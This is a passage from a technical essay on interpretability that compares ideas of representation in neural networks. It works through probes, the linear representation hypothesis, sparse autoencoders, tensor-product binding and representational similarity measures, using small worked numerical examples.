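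The other objections are harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer would make the diagonal play the role of unit 3. The layer has no unit-by-unit activation function, so no set of axes is special. They reply that a similar change in GPT-2 would have to mix the activity of separate components. Wu and colleagues also object that swapping along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as failing to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share the signal, so one component can matter even if it can't change the answer by itself.

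Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to compare such results without deciding what to call them. They prove that if we split a change in a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole change. In the toy network they add up exactly, because the network is linear. Copying along the diagonal raises the output by 4, and so does copying unit 3. Copying along the other diagonal, which raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2, reduces the output by 4. The total is 4, the same as copying everything. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole when the rest has the opposite effect. This doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

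Replacing a learned direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole state. In a small model given film reviews, DAS found a direction just before the output with three times the effect of replacing the entire input. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed it to target the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess vanished across 14 models. By their standard, the good direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated too, since its effect is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Comparing a learned direction with the whole state takes little compute, and a large excess is a good reason to look for a dormant pathway.

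### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property, and connects each to probes. The part's activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property.

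A selective probe can show that an activity pattern meets the first criterion. Ablation is the natural test of the second, as long as a new probe confirms that the information is gone. To test the third, we can replace the activity with activity from a different input and see whether the model behaves as though the property had changed. In the counting network, the CLS token in the final layers does well on all three. Probes can read the count from it, the answer depends on it, and replacing its activity with that from another image makes the network answer "two" when the image contains one object. The object patches in the final layers fail the second criterion. Those in the middle layers affect the answer, but the probe results leave unclear whether they represent the count or something less precise.

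The diagonal in the toy network shows that all these tests can be too easy to pass. A probe can read x along it, because activity in that direction is proportional to x. Ablating it reduces the output to 0 for every x, and copying activity along it makes the network respond as if x were 5. On these results alone, the diagonal would count as a representation of x just as much as unit 3. To tell them apart, we need to know how the signal travels when nobody intervenes on the network. Makelov and colleagues therefore checked which earlier components write to the residual-stream direction and which later ones read from it.

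*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the different objection that Harding's criteria are relative to a task. The same activity could represent a property for one task and not for another, which makes claims about representation less general and less useful for explanation. I'm not sure this can be avoided. An ablation measures damage to performance on a particular task, and nesting depth may well be essential to a network that has to report it but not to one that only has to match brackets.

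The same paper questions whether misrepresentation belongs among the criteria, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success. Baker and colleagues give the example of an animal that treats many harmless noises as predators. Its state is often wrong, but fleeing unnecessarily does it much less harm than being eaten would. So researchers shouldn't infer from successful behaviour that the representation supporting it is accurate, or assume that every failure comes from an inaccurate one.

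### What researchers assume a representation is

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* also uses three criteria, but applies them to papers about networks. The first is whether a paper treats units and features as things in their own right or only as nodes in a web of relations. The second is whether it takes the structure in a network to be discovered in the data or imposed by the design and training. If the structure is taken to be discovered, the third is whether that structure is an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. The answers place a paper in one of four philosophical positions.

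Of five papers analysed, three fell under structural idealism, the view that people impose structures to organise and predict experience. None fell under structural realism, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them. One person chose and classified the papers, selecting them partly because they could be read without specialist knowledge, so these proportions are weak evidence about the field.

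No probe or ablation could satisfy these criteria, because they concern what authors take for granted. A researcher who thinks training imposes the features and one who thinks training discovers them could run the same experiment on the same hidden state and agree about every number. Evidence might still bear on one difference the paper suggests. If networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should converge on the same ones. Testing this means comparing several networks instead of probing one.

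## Can directions in activation space reconcile the two senses?

Linear probes and steering vectors work only if a property corresponds to some direction in a network's activity. Much current interpretability work goes further and assumes that an activity pattern is a sum of vectors, one for each feature of the input. This is the linear representation hypothesis. If it is true, a feature's vector resembles a word embedding because its numbers are the same for every input. It also resembles a distributed representation in the 1986 sense because it is a pattern over many units, which is added to the layer's activity whenever the feature is present.

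### Adding feature vectors

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the hypothesis as

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Here a(x) is a layer's activity on the input x, φ₁ to φₙ (phi) are the feature vectors, and each f is how strongly the input has the corresponding feature. The vectors stay fixed after training, while the strengths change with the input.

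Suppose a layer of three units has the vector [1, 2, 0] for "animal" and [2, −1, 1] for "plural". If "dogs" has the animal feature at strength 2 and the plural feature at strength 1, the activity is 2 × [1, 2, 0] + [2, −1, 1], which is [4, 3, 1]. To recover the strength of "animal", we take the inner product of the activity with the animal vector and divide by that vector's squared length, which gives (4 + 6 + 0)/5 = 2. The same calculation for "plural" gives (8 − 3 + 1)/6 = 1.

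Each feature uses at least two units, and units 1 and 2 take part in both features, so the code is distributed in Hinton and colleagues' sense. But no table in the network's file has a row for "animal" or "plural", so researchers have to infer from the activity which vectors the network adds and how many there are.

The recovery was exact because the two vectors are perpendicular. If the vector for "plural" were [2, 0, 1], the activity would be [4, 4, 1] and the same calculation would give "animal" a strength of 2.4 instead of 2. Masip and colleagues measure this overlap with a feature's allocated capacity, which is the square of the feature vector's inner product with itself, divided by the sum of the squares of its inner products with all the feature vectors, including itself. For "animal" it falls from 1 to 25/29, or 0.86. A different readout could still recover the correct strength, since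 halving unit 2's activity gives exactly 2. But once a layer has more features than units, no set of linear readouts can be exact for every combination of strengths.

### More features than units

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper on toy networks by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. These networks had to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Because the researchers supplied the strengths, they knew exactly which features existed.

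The smallest case has two on-off features, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit. The network could use the unit for x₁ and ignore x₂. Or it could give the features opposite directions, so that the hidden activity is h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Features present | Hidden activity | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
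| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average error is 2p² when the features share the unit and p when the network ignores x₂. Sharing is therefore better when p is below one half. For features present 10% of the time, sharing gives an average error of 0.02 and ignoring x₂ gives 0.1. For features present 80% of the time, the errors are 1.28 and 0.8, so ignoring x₂ is better.

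Elhage, Hume and colleagues found the same trade-off in training. When features were often present, their networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which is superposition in Olah's sense.

Larger layers have room for many directions that are almost perpendicular. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03. If 25 other features are active at strength 1, the error in reading one feature is typically about 0.16, which a threshold can usually remove. With 400 active, the error is about 0.63. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) lists two usual assumptions behind the sum, both of which keep this error small: most strengths are zero, and the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

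### Reading a concept and changing it

A "direction for gender" could be the offset between "king" and "queen", the weights of a probe, or a vector that makes the model write about a woman. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how the three are related at a language model's output. There, the score of each word in the vocabulary is the inner product of the model's final hidden state for the text so far and a stored output vector for that word.

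They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and language are separable, for example, because "king" can change to "queen" without changing language, and to "roi" without changing gender.

| Word | Output vector |
|---|---|
| king | 0, 0 |
| queen | 2, 0 |
| roi | 1, 1 |
| reine | 3, 1 |

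The change from male to female is [2, 0] in both languages, and the change from English to French is [1, 1] for both genders. The inner product of the hidden state with [2, 0] equals the model's score for "queen" minus its score for "king", so the offset between the stored vectors works as a probe.

The vector [1, 0] works less well for steering. Adding it to the hidden state raises "queen" by 2 relative to "king", but it also raises "roi" by 1, so the model becomes more likely to switch to French. Adding [1, −1] also raises "queen" by 2 but leaves "roi" level with "king". The best vector for changing gender is therefore 45 degrees from the best one for reading it.

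Park and colleagues connect the two with a new inner product, chosen so that causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Training doesn't determine the right one, because, as with word2vec's two tables, we can transform the hidden states and the output vectors together without changing any prediction. They assume that a random word's value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one, and arrive at

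⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. For the four words above, its inverse has the rows [1, −1] and [−1, 5]. Multiplying the offset [2, 0] by this matrix gives [2, −2], which points in the same direction as the good steering vector. The ordinary inner product of the gender and language offsets is 2, but their causal inner product is 0.

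Apart from the embedding layer, this is the most direct link between the two senses of representation. The output vectors are parameters, which stay the same for every input, and the hidden state is activity. Yet these parameters alone determine which change in activity will make the model output "queen".

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts correspond to directions in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It used 27 concepts, such as plural, past tense and French to Spanish, and compared each word pair's offset with the average offset of the concept's other pairs. In 26 concepts, the offsets were clearly better aligned than those of random pairs; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender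 direction didn't. Adding the gender steering vector to the model's state after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word.

The steering results are better evidence than the perpendicularity. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that this kind of perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues agree that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and add that rescaling by the covariance can produce the effect for concepts that are not separable. The formula also isn't unique, because Park and colleagues' assumptions leave one free number per dimension and they chose the simplest values.

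The method works only for concepts with two opposite values that single tokens can express, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. A feature such as "is an animal" has no natural opposite, so Park et al. extended the theory to such features in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. But the proofs still apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

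### Which linear hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. One counterexample would refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, but no number of them could refute the weak form, that some features are directions.

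They propose that any claim about what a network represents should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and state whether it concerns what the activity contains or what the network uses. The result can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy when predicting whether a square was black or white, but 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

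Training data also affects which relations a model represents linearly. In two language models, Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between subjects and objects that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not between pairs that appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes between being able to read a property linearly and having a consistent direction for it. In the local code for coloured shapes, a linear probe can detect red, but there is no common direction from red to green, because turning a red circle green changes two units and turning a red square green changes two others. In the semi-local code, both changes turn off the "red" unit and turn on the "green" one.

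*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that probes and steering vectors also behave differently when we change the axes. If we double one coordinate in every hidden state, the steering vector's entry for that coordinate has to double as well, but the probe's weight has to halve. A high cosine between the two therefore means little unless we have a reason to prefer one scale.

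### Learning the features from activity

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find the feature vectors without being told what the features are. It takes a layer's activity a and computes

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + d

The first line produces a list of feature strengths, usually far longer than the list of units. The second rebuilds the activity from them. E and D are grids of weights, and b and d are biases. In the standard version, training minimises

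‖a − â‖² + c(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large strengths, with weight c. A common variant, the top-k autoencoder, keeps only the k largest strengths instead of penalising their size. The columns of D are the learned feature vectors, and researchers infer what each one might mean from the inputs that activate it.

To see what the penalty does, take the activity [2, 2] and feature vectors of length 1. With the vectors [1, 0] and [0, 1], the strengths are 2 and 2, for a total of 4. With the single vector [0.71, 0.71], the strength is 2.83. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, so training prefers the diagonal vector because it costs less. (The lengths have to be fixed, or the autoencoder could cheat by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller.)

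This objective doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with the activity. Without the penalty, we could mix the features together and undo the mixing in D, with no effect on the reconstruction. Yao and colleagues note that sparsity narrows the possible answers but generally leaves more than one.

Autoencoders have nevertheless found features that people recognise. Lee and colleagues mention one for words beginning with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model wrote about the bridge. But, as with the dormant unit in the toy network, successful steering doesn't establish what the model does without intervention.

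Barez and colleagues list several known problems, including duplicated features, features that split into narrower ones, and features that change when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed. The last is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that autoencoders discover the network's own features, because the network is the same each time. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same instability in transcoders.

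Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested autoencoders on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They had a good idea of what the autoencoders should find, which was one feature for each word in each position, such as "actor as subject". They measured a feature's quality as the probability that it is more active on a sentence with the matching concept than on one without it, so chance level is 50%. They also built autoencoders directly from a formula for how the model combines words and positions, without the usual training.

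| Model | Autoencoder | Variation reconstructed | Feature quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Top-k | 98.0% | 72.5% |
| ModernBERT | Trained with the concepts as labels | 96.8% | 99.99% |
| ModernBERT | Built from the formula | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Top-k | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Trained with the concepts as labels | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built from the formula | 98.5% | 99.9% |

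For ModernBERT, the autoencoder with the best reconstruction had by far the worst features. In the four models not shown, top-k quality ranged from 81% to 94%. The comparison is a little unfair to the top-k autoencoders, which had no labels and may have found real features that the researchers didn't list. But it shows that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of having found the right features.

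### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known counterexample to the strong hypothesis is that some language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found these circles in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

Suppose a network represents Monday as [1, 0] and each later day by rotating that vector another seventh of a turn. Tuesday is then [0.62, 0.78] and Sunday is [0.62, −0.78]. The first coordinate can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and any other single direction also separates some days poorly. "The next day" isn't a constant vector either, since the step from Monday to Tuesday is [−0.38, 0.78] but the step from Thursday to Friday is [0, −0.87]. The angle between consecutive days is constant, however, so the network can add two days to any day by rotating its vector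 two-sevenths of a turn. Rotating Sunday by one-seventh gives Monday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

A linear probe can still recognise each day, since, for example, only Monday has a first coordinate above 0.8. We could keep the sum of feature vectors by giving each day its own vector, but the formula would then leave out the order of the week, which is the useful part. Yao and colleagues consider the circle compatible with a broader linear hypothesis in which a feature can have more than one dimension, because the circle lies in a plane. This seems right, but it means dropping the idea that one direction with one strength is enough.

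Other features are more sharply curved. Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA-3 8B, and for the periodic table in LLaMA-3 70B. On a spiral, a number can be close to others one full turn away as well as to its immediate neighbours. An autoencoder that finds single directions would have to cover such a curve with many separate features, and a reader of the feature list might not notice that they form a curve.

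### When the same words mean something else

Curved features are a problem for the idea that each feature is a line. Adding vectors also loses word order. If a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. This is the binding problem from the 1986 chapter, which Hinton and colleagues addressed by combining each item with its role.

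Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, generalized this. Each item, which he calls a filler, has one vector, and its role has another. Multiplying each number in the filler vector by each number in the role vector gives a grid, their tensor product. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

Let "cats" be [1, 2], "dogs" [2, −1], the subject role [1, 1] and the object role [1, −1]. We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

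| Part | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| dogs as object | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| **cats chase dogs** | 3, −1 | 1, 3 |
| dogs as subject | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| cats as object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **dogs chase cats** | 3, 1 | 1, −3 |

The plain sum of the two word vectors is [3, 1] in both cases, but the grids differ. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we take the inner product of each row with [0.5, 0.5], which gives [1, 2], the vector for "cats". Using [0.5, −0.5] instead gives the object, [2, −1], the vector for "dogs". Smolensky calls this unbinding. It works because [0.5, 0.5] has an inner product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role.

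All four numbers in the grid depend on both words and both roles, so no part of the grid represents only the subject. If the roles were [1, 0] and [0, 1] instead, each role would have its own column. The scheme with a separate group of units for each role is therefore a special case of this one.

Exact unbinding requires role vectors that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and n such vectors need at least n units. Ambiguity can still return when the vectors for whole strings are added together. Adding "ax" and "by" gives the same total as adding "ay" and "bx", because both pairs have a and b in first position and x and y in second. Two dots on a grid could be confused with two others for the same reason.

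### Replacing a network's activity with a formula

Smolensky designed tensor products by hand. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn them, using a method called DISCOVER. They first choose a set of roles, such as positions in a list. They then learn filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear transformation that together approximate the network's own activity as closely as possible. The formula is

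W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where ⊗ is the tensor product and W squeezes and reshapes the grid to the size of the network's vector. Finally, they put the formula's output in place of the real activity and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. With roles based on a letter's position from both ends, the formula worked at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten trained copies. Roles based only on position from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense for reversing, while roles based only on position from the left did badly. When every letter has the same role, the formula reduces to a plain sum, which failed at this task. The plain sum worked well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, because their original order is then irrelevant.

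With two-sided positions, average accuracy was never below 97.3% across four kinds of network and three tasks. Having more numbers to adjust doesn't alone explain this success, because a scheme with 729 roles, which named each letter's neighbours, did worse than the two-sided scheme with 21.

For language models, they used the hidden state at the full stop, which can contain information about the whole preceding sentence. They studied Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They separately trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the real hidden state, then gave it the formula's version. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed every sentence correctly in every model. For lists of three to five nouns, it did about as well with the formula's hidden states as with the real ones.

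With more complex sentences, the decoder often did better on the formula's approximations than on the model's real hidden states. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the approximations and 71% from the real states. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model has a noisy tensor product, while the formula produces a clean one. The formula has another advantage, because it receives the correct words and positions as input and so includes words that the hidden state may have lost. The 96% is therefore evidence that the decoder can read this kind of structure, but it doesn't show that the model's state contains all of it.

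### Does the model itself use the structure?

A separate decoder can't show what a language model uses, so McCoy and colleagues ran a harder test on GPT-OSS. They gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the varying part of the input with the formula's approximations, left those for the fixed instructions unchanged, and let the model write its own answer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

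In these approximations, each token's vector contains information about that token and all the earlier ones, each with its own role. A simpler formula, in which each vector contains information about only its own token, did worse. This differs from treating a hidden state as the representation of one word.

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can subtract one part and add another. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the part for 3 in its position with the part for 8 in that position, and the model usually answered −34 instead of −14. They could also move a word by keeping the filler and changing its role. After such an edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model responded as though the economists were polite.

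| Edit to GPT-OSS's activity | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |

The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Editing only the affected token's vectors worked almost as well as editing the other tokens' vectors too when the change was to a filler, but much less well when it was to a role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about structure more widely across tokens than information about which word is present.

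These edits are strong evidence that the model uses something with this structure. They don't show how it computes the vectors, and McCoy and colleagues don't suggest that it multiplies fillers by roles. The researchers also supplied the roles, using a separate rule for each task to find, for example, the second letter of the list called x. The sentences and problems followed fixed patterns, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on ordinary text.

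### A separate vector for every pair?

Tensor products are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, because every tensor product is a vector and the total is a sum of these vectors. We could keep the original formula and treat "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated features, but the 300 nouns and 12 positions in the list experiment would then take 3,600 vectors. The tensor product needs 300 filler vectors, 12 role vectors and one shared transformation.

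To test which description is better, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in other positions but never in third place. The network's own training data had included every combination. If the network used an unrelated vector for each pair, the missing pairs could not be inferred from the others. At best, the formula could match n leftover letters to n empty positions at random, which has a one in n! chance of being right, or one in six for three letters. The formula did far better than this for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks (all but arithmetic), and for nearly all the small networks.

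Zhang and McCoy describe tensor products as including the linear hypothesis and adding structure to it. They show that this structure predicts several familiar results, which is the best reason to prefer tensor products to a plain list of features. If two sequences differ only in their second number, subtracting one representation from the other cancels everything else, so any other pair that differs in the same way has the same offset. On sequences of six numbers, analogies based on such offsets ranked the right answer first 99.2% of the time, even when the question's own sequences were allowed as answers. A linear probe for a sentence's subject amounts to unbinding. In three language models, the effects of activation patching calculated from the tensor product formula were almost identical to the measured effects.

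The same structure could mislead someone interpreting a sparse autoencoder's features. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a model that adds information about the previous token after multiplying it by a matrix A. If v is the vector for toxic content, the hidden state can then contain v for the current token and Av for the previous one. An autoencoder would list v and Av as two features, which they call echoes. A probe trained on harmless final words might find only Av, even though changing v would do more to make the next word less toxic.

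Tensor products can also describe a case where linear probes fail. Lee and colleagues mention that Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks storing a token's position in concentric layers instead of separate directions. A similar, invented code with two units represents "cat" as [1, 0] and "dog" as [0, 1], and multiplies the second word's vector in a sequence by 0.1.

| Sequence | Activity |
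|---|---|
| cat, cat | 1.1, 0 |
| cat, dog | 1, 0.1 |
| dog, cat | 0.1, 1 |
| dog, dog | 0, 1.1 |

All four patterns are different, and a probe can identify the first word by checking whether the first number is above 0.5. But the patterns lie on a straight line, and the second word alternates along it between cat and dog, so no linear probe can identify it. The code is still a tensor product, with the single numbers 1 and 0.1 as its roles. These roles aren't linearly independent, so exact unbinding is impossible. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments, linear probes likewise failed at some positions in two kinds of recurrent network, while the formula's approximations still led to the right output 99.97% of the time on average.

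A filler vector comes closer than a feature direction to reconciling the two senses of representation. Like a row in an embedding table, it stays the same each time it is used, and the researchers' formula specifies how it contributes to a different activity pattern in each role. But the filler vectors are part of that formula, and nobody has shown that the network stores them.

A network with this structure will not necessarily extend it to new cases. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may learn systematic vectors only for the combinations it was trained on, and compare this to word2vec. Its vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" may be systematically related, but if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training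 would not have put its vector in the right place.

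## How does the choice of sense change what is concluded about a trained network?

Three researchers can study the same trained network, make no errors, and still disagree about what it represents. The first treats each activity pattern as a vector and looks only at distances and directions, which stay the same when the axes rotate. The second looks at what each unit responds to, and the third looks at the weights, which store what the network has learned. They reach different conclusions about whether two networks share a representation, which of a network's computations matter most, and where a network represents a particular fact.

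### Do two networks share a representation?

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's activity patterns represent meaning by their positions in a space with one dimension per unit, with similar meanings producing nearby patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this can't be used to determine when two people, or two networks, mean the same thing. Comparing positions in two spaces seems to require knowing that their dimensions have the same meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. If the networks have different numbers of units, their spaces don't even have the same number of dimensions.

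Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, reply that two networks' dimensions don't need to match. They agree with Fodor and Lepore that, on Churchland's view, a pattern's meaning depends on its relations to all other patterns. But those relations are distances, so we can measure them within each network and then compare the two sets of distances.

They tried this on networks with three hidden units, trained to sort 627 light readings from colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the readings in four ways and trained five networks on each encoding. The distances between hidden patterns always correlated above 0.87 among networks with the same encoding, and they correlated above 0.8 across three of the encodings.

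Those three encodings were already similar before training, with correlations of about 0.6 or more between their input distances. The fourth encoding numbered the samples, and its input distances were almost uncorrelated with the others. Networks trained on it still developed hidden patterns that resembled those of the other networks, though somewhat less closely. This is better evidence that training produced the similarity. However, all the networks learned the same five labels, and any layer that puts each colour in its own cluster will have short distances within colours and long ones between them. The correlations may therefore show little more than that the networks assigned the same labels.

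The method answers the objection about dimensions, but it doesn't show that matching distances are enough for matching meanings. Laakso and Cottrell still had to use their knowledge of which colour sample had produced each pattern to pair up the patterns of the two networks.

### Matching distances without matching units

Suppose two networks each have two hidden units, with these activities for three words.

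| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 5, 0 | 3, 4 |
| wolf | 5, 5 | 7, 1 |
| truck | 15, 5 | 13, 9 |

In both networks, "dog" and "wolf" are 5 apart, "dog" and "truck" are 11.2 apart, and "wolf" and "truck" are 10 apart. But no unit in B behaves like a unit in A. A's first unit doesn't distinguish "dog" from "wolf" and its second doesn't distinguish "wolf" from "truck", while both of B's units respond differently to all three words.

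The two networks share a representation if their activity patterns are compared as vectors, but not if the patterns are compared unit by unit. The networks' weights also differ, so anyone comparing the weights has to work out whether the differences cancel from one layer to the next.

Neuroscientists use distances in the same way in representational similarity analysis (RSA). If aᵢ is network A's pattern for input i and bᵢ is network B's, a simple version is

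RSA = correlation of ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖ with ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖ over all pairs of inputs

For A and B, this is 1. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes a table of such dissimilarities as a summary that abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. This abstraction is useful for comparing brains, because no two brains have matching neurons, but it prevents RSA from detecting the difference between the units of A and B.

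Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses inner products instead of distances. For the linear version, we subtract each unit's average activity and make a table K of the inner products between every pair of patterns in one network. We do the same for the other network to get a table L. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables. For A and B it is also 1.

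Both scores can be high even when one network has lost an important distinction. Suppose network C has a single unit, with activity 5 for "dog", 5 for "wolf" and 15 for "truck". No later layer could distinguish dogs from wolves, because their patterns are identical. Yet comparing C with A gives 0.98 on both measures, because most of the variation in A is between the truck and the two animals.

### Translating one embedding space into another

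If two models have similar enough geometry, it should be possible to translate vectors from one to the other without knowing which vectors correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embeddings, the activity patterns that a model produces for whole passages. Its method, vec2vec, is trained on about a million vectors from each of two models, with the two sets computed from different texts. It learns to map both sets into a common space and from there into either original space.

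The translator is trained to produce vectors that a second network cannot distinguish from genuine ones, while the second network is trained to tell them apart. A vector should also return to where it started after going into the common space and back, or to the other model's space and back. Translation should also preserve the inner products between vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed either the requirement about returning from the other model's space or the one about inner products, the translator stopped working.

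The test was to translate vectors for new texts and find the nearest to each among 8,192 genuine vectors in the target space. Some results follow for GTE and GTR, two models built on different transformers, and for CLIP, whose training included images.

| Translation | Average cosine | Right text is nearest | Average rank of right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to GTR, no translation | 0.04 | 0% | 4,084 |
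| GTE to GTR, older matching method | 0.70 | 0% | 3,064 |
| GTE to GTR, vec2vec | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| GTE to GTR, vec2vec, medical records | 0.69 | 12% | 257 |
| Granite to CLIP, vec2vec | 0.78 | 35% | 227 |

The older method has an average cosine of 0.70 but never finds the right text, so the cosine column is poor evidence that a translation is correct. The third column is much better evidence. Across 20 pairings of five text models, vec2vec ranked the right text first between 82% and 100% of the time on material like its training data, though in some pairings the two models were already so alike that the untranslated vectors did just as well. On medical records, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%.

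The translated vectors also keep some of the texts' content. For some pairs of models, an existing program that recovers text from vectors revealed information about up to 80% of a set of company emails, as judged by a language model.

This is strong evidence that text embedding models share a lot of structure, but weaker evidence that networks in general do. Training the translators was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, the method almost always failed. The translator is also nonlinear, so it can work even if distances differ between the two spaces. A good text embedding puts passages with similar meanings close together, so we would most expect models to agree in their final vectors. The result doesn't show whether the models have similar units or compute their vectors in similar ways.

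### The same function with different distances

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have very different distances between their hidden patterns. They study networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, so the output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

As with word2vec's two tables, we can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse without changing any output, but most choices of Q change the distances between hidden patterns. Braun and colleagues arranged one network's hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

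Networks with a ReLU allow fewer such changes, but still enough to make a comparison misleading. We can give network A a third hidden unit with activity 20 for "wolf" and 0 for the other two words, and set its outgoing weights to 0. This leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the distance between "dog" and "wolf" from 5 to 20.6. The RSA score between the old and new versions of A is −0.53.

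Braun and colleagues made similar changes to a network that recognises handwritten digits. In another experiment, they adjusted its weights until its hidden activity on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit it assigned to any training image. It is even easier to do the reverse, by keeping a hidden layer fixed and changing the weights after it so that the same patterns serve a different function.

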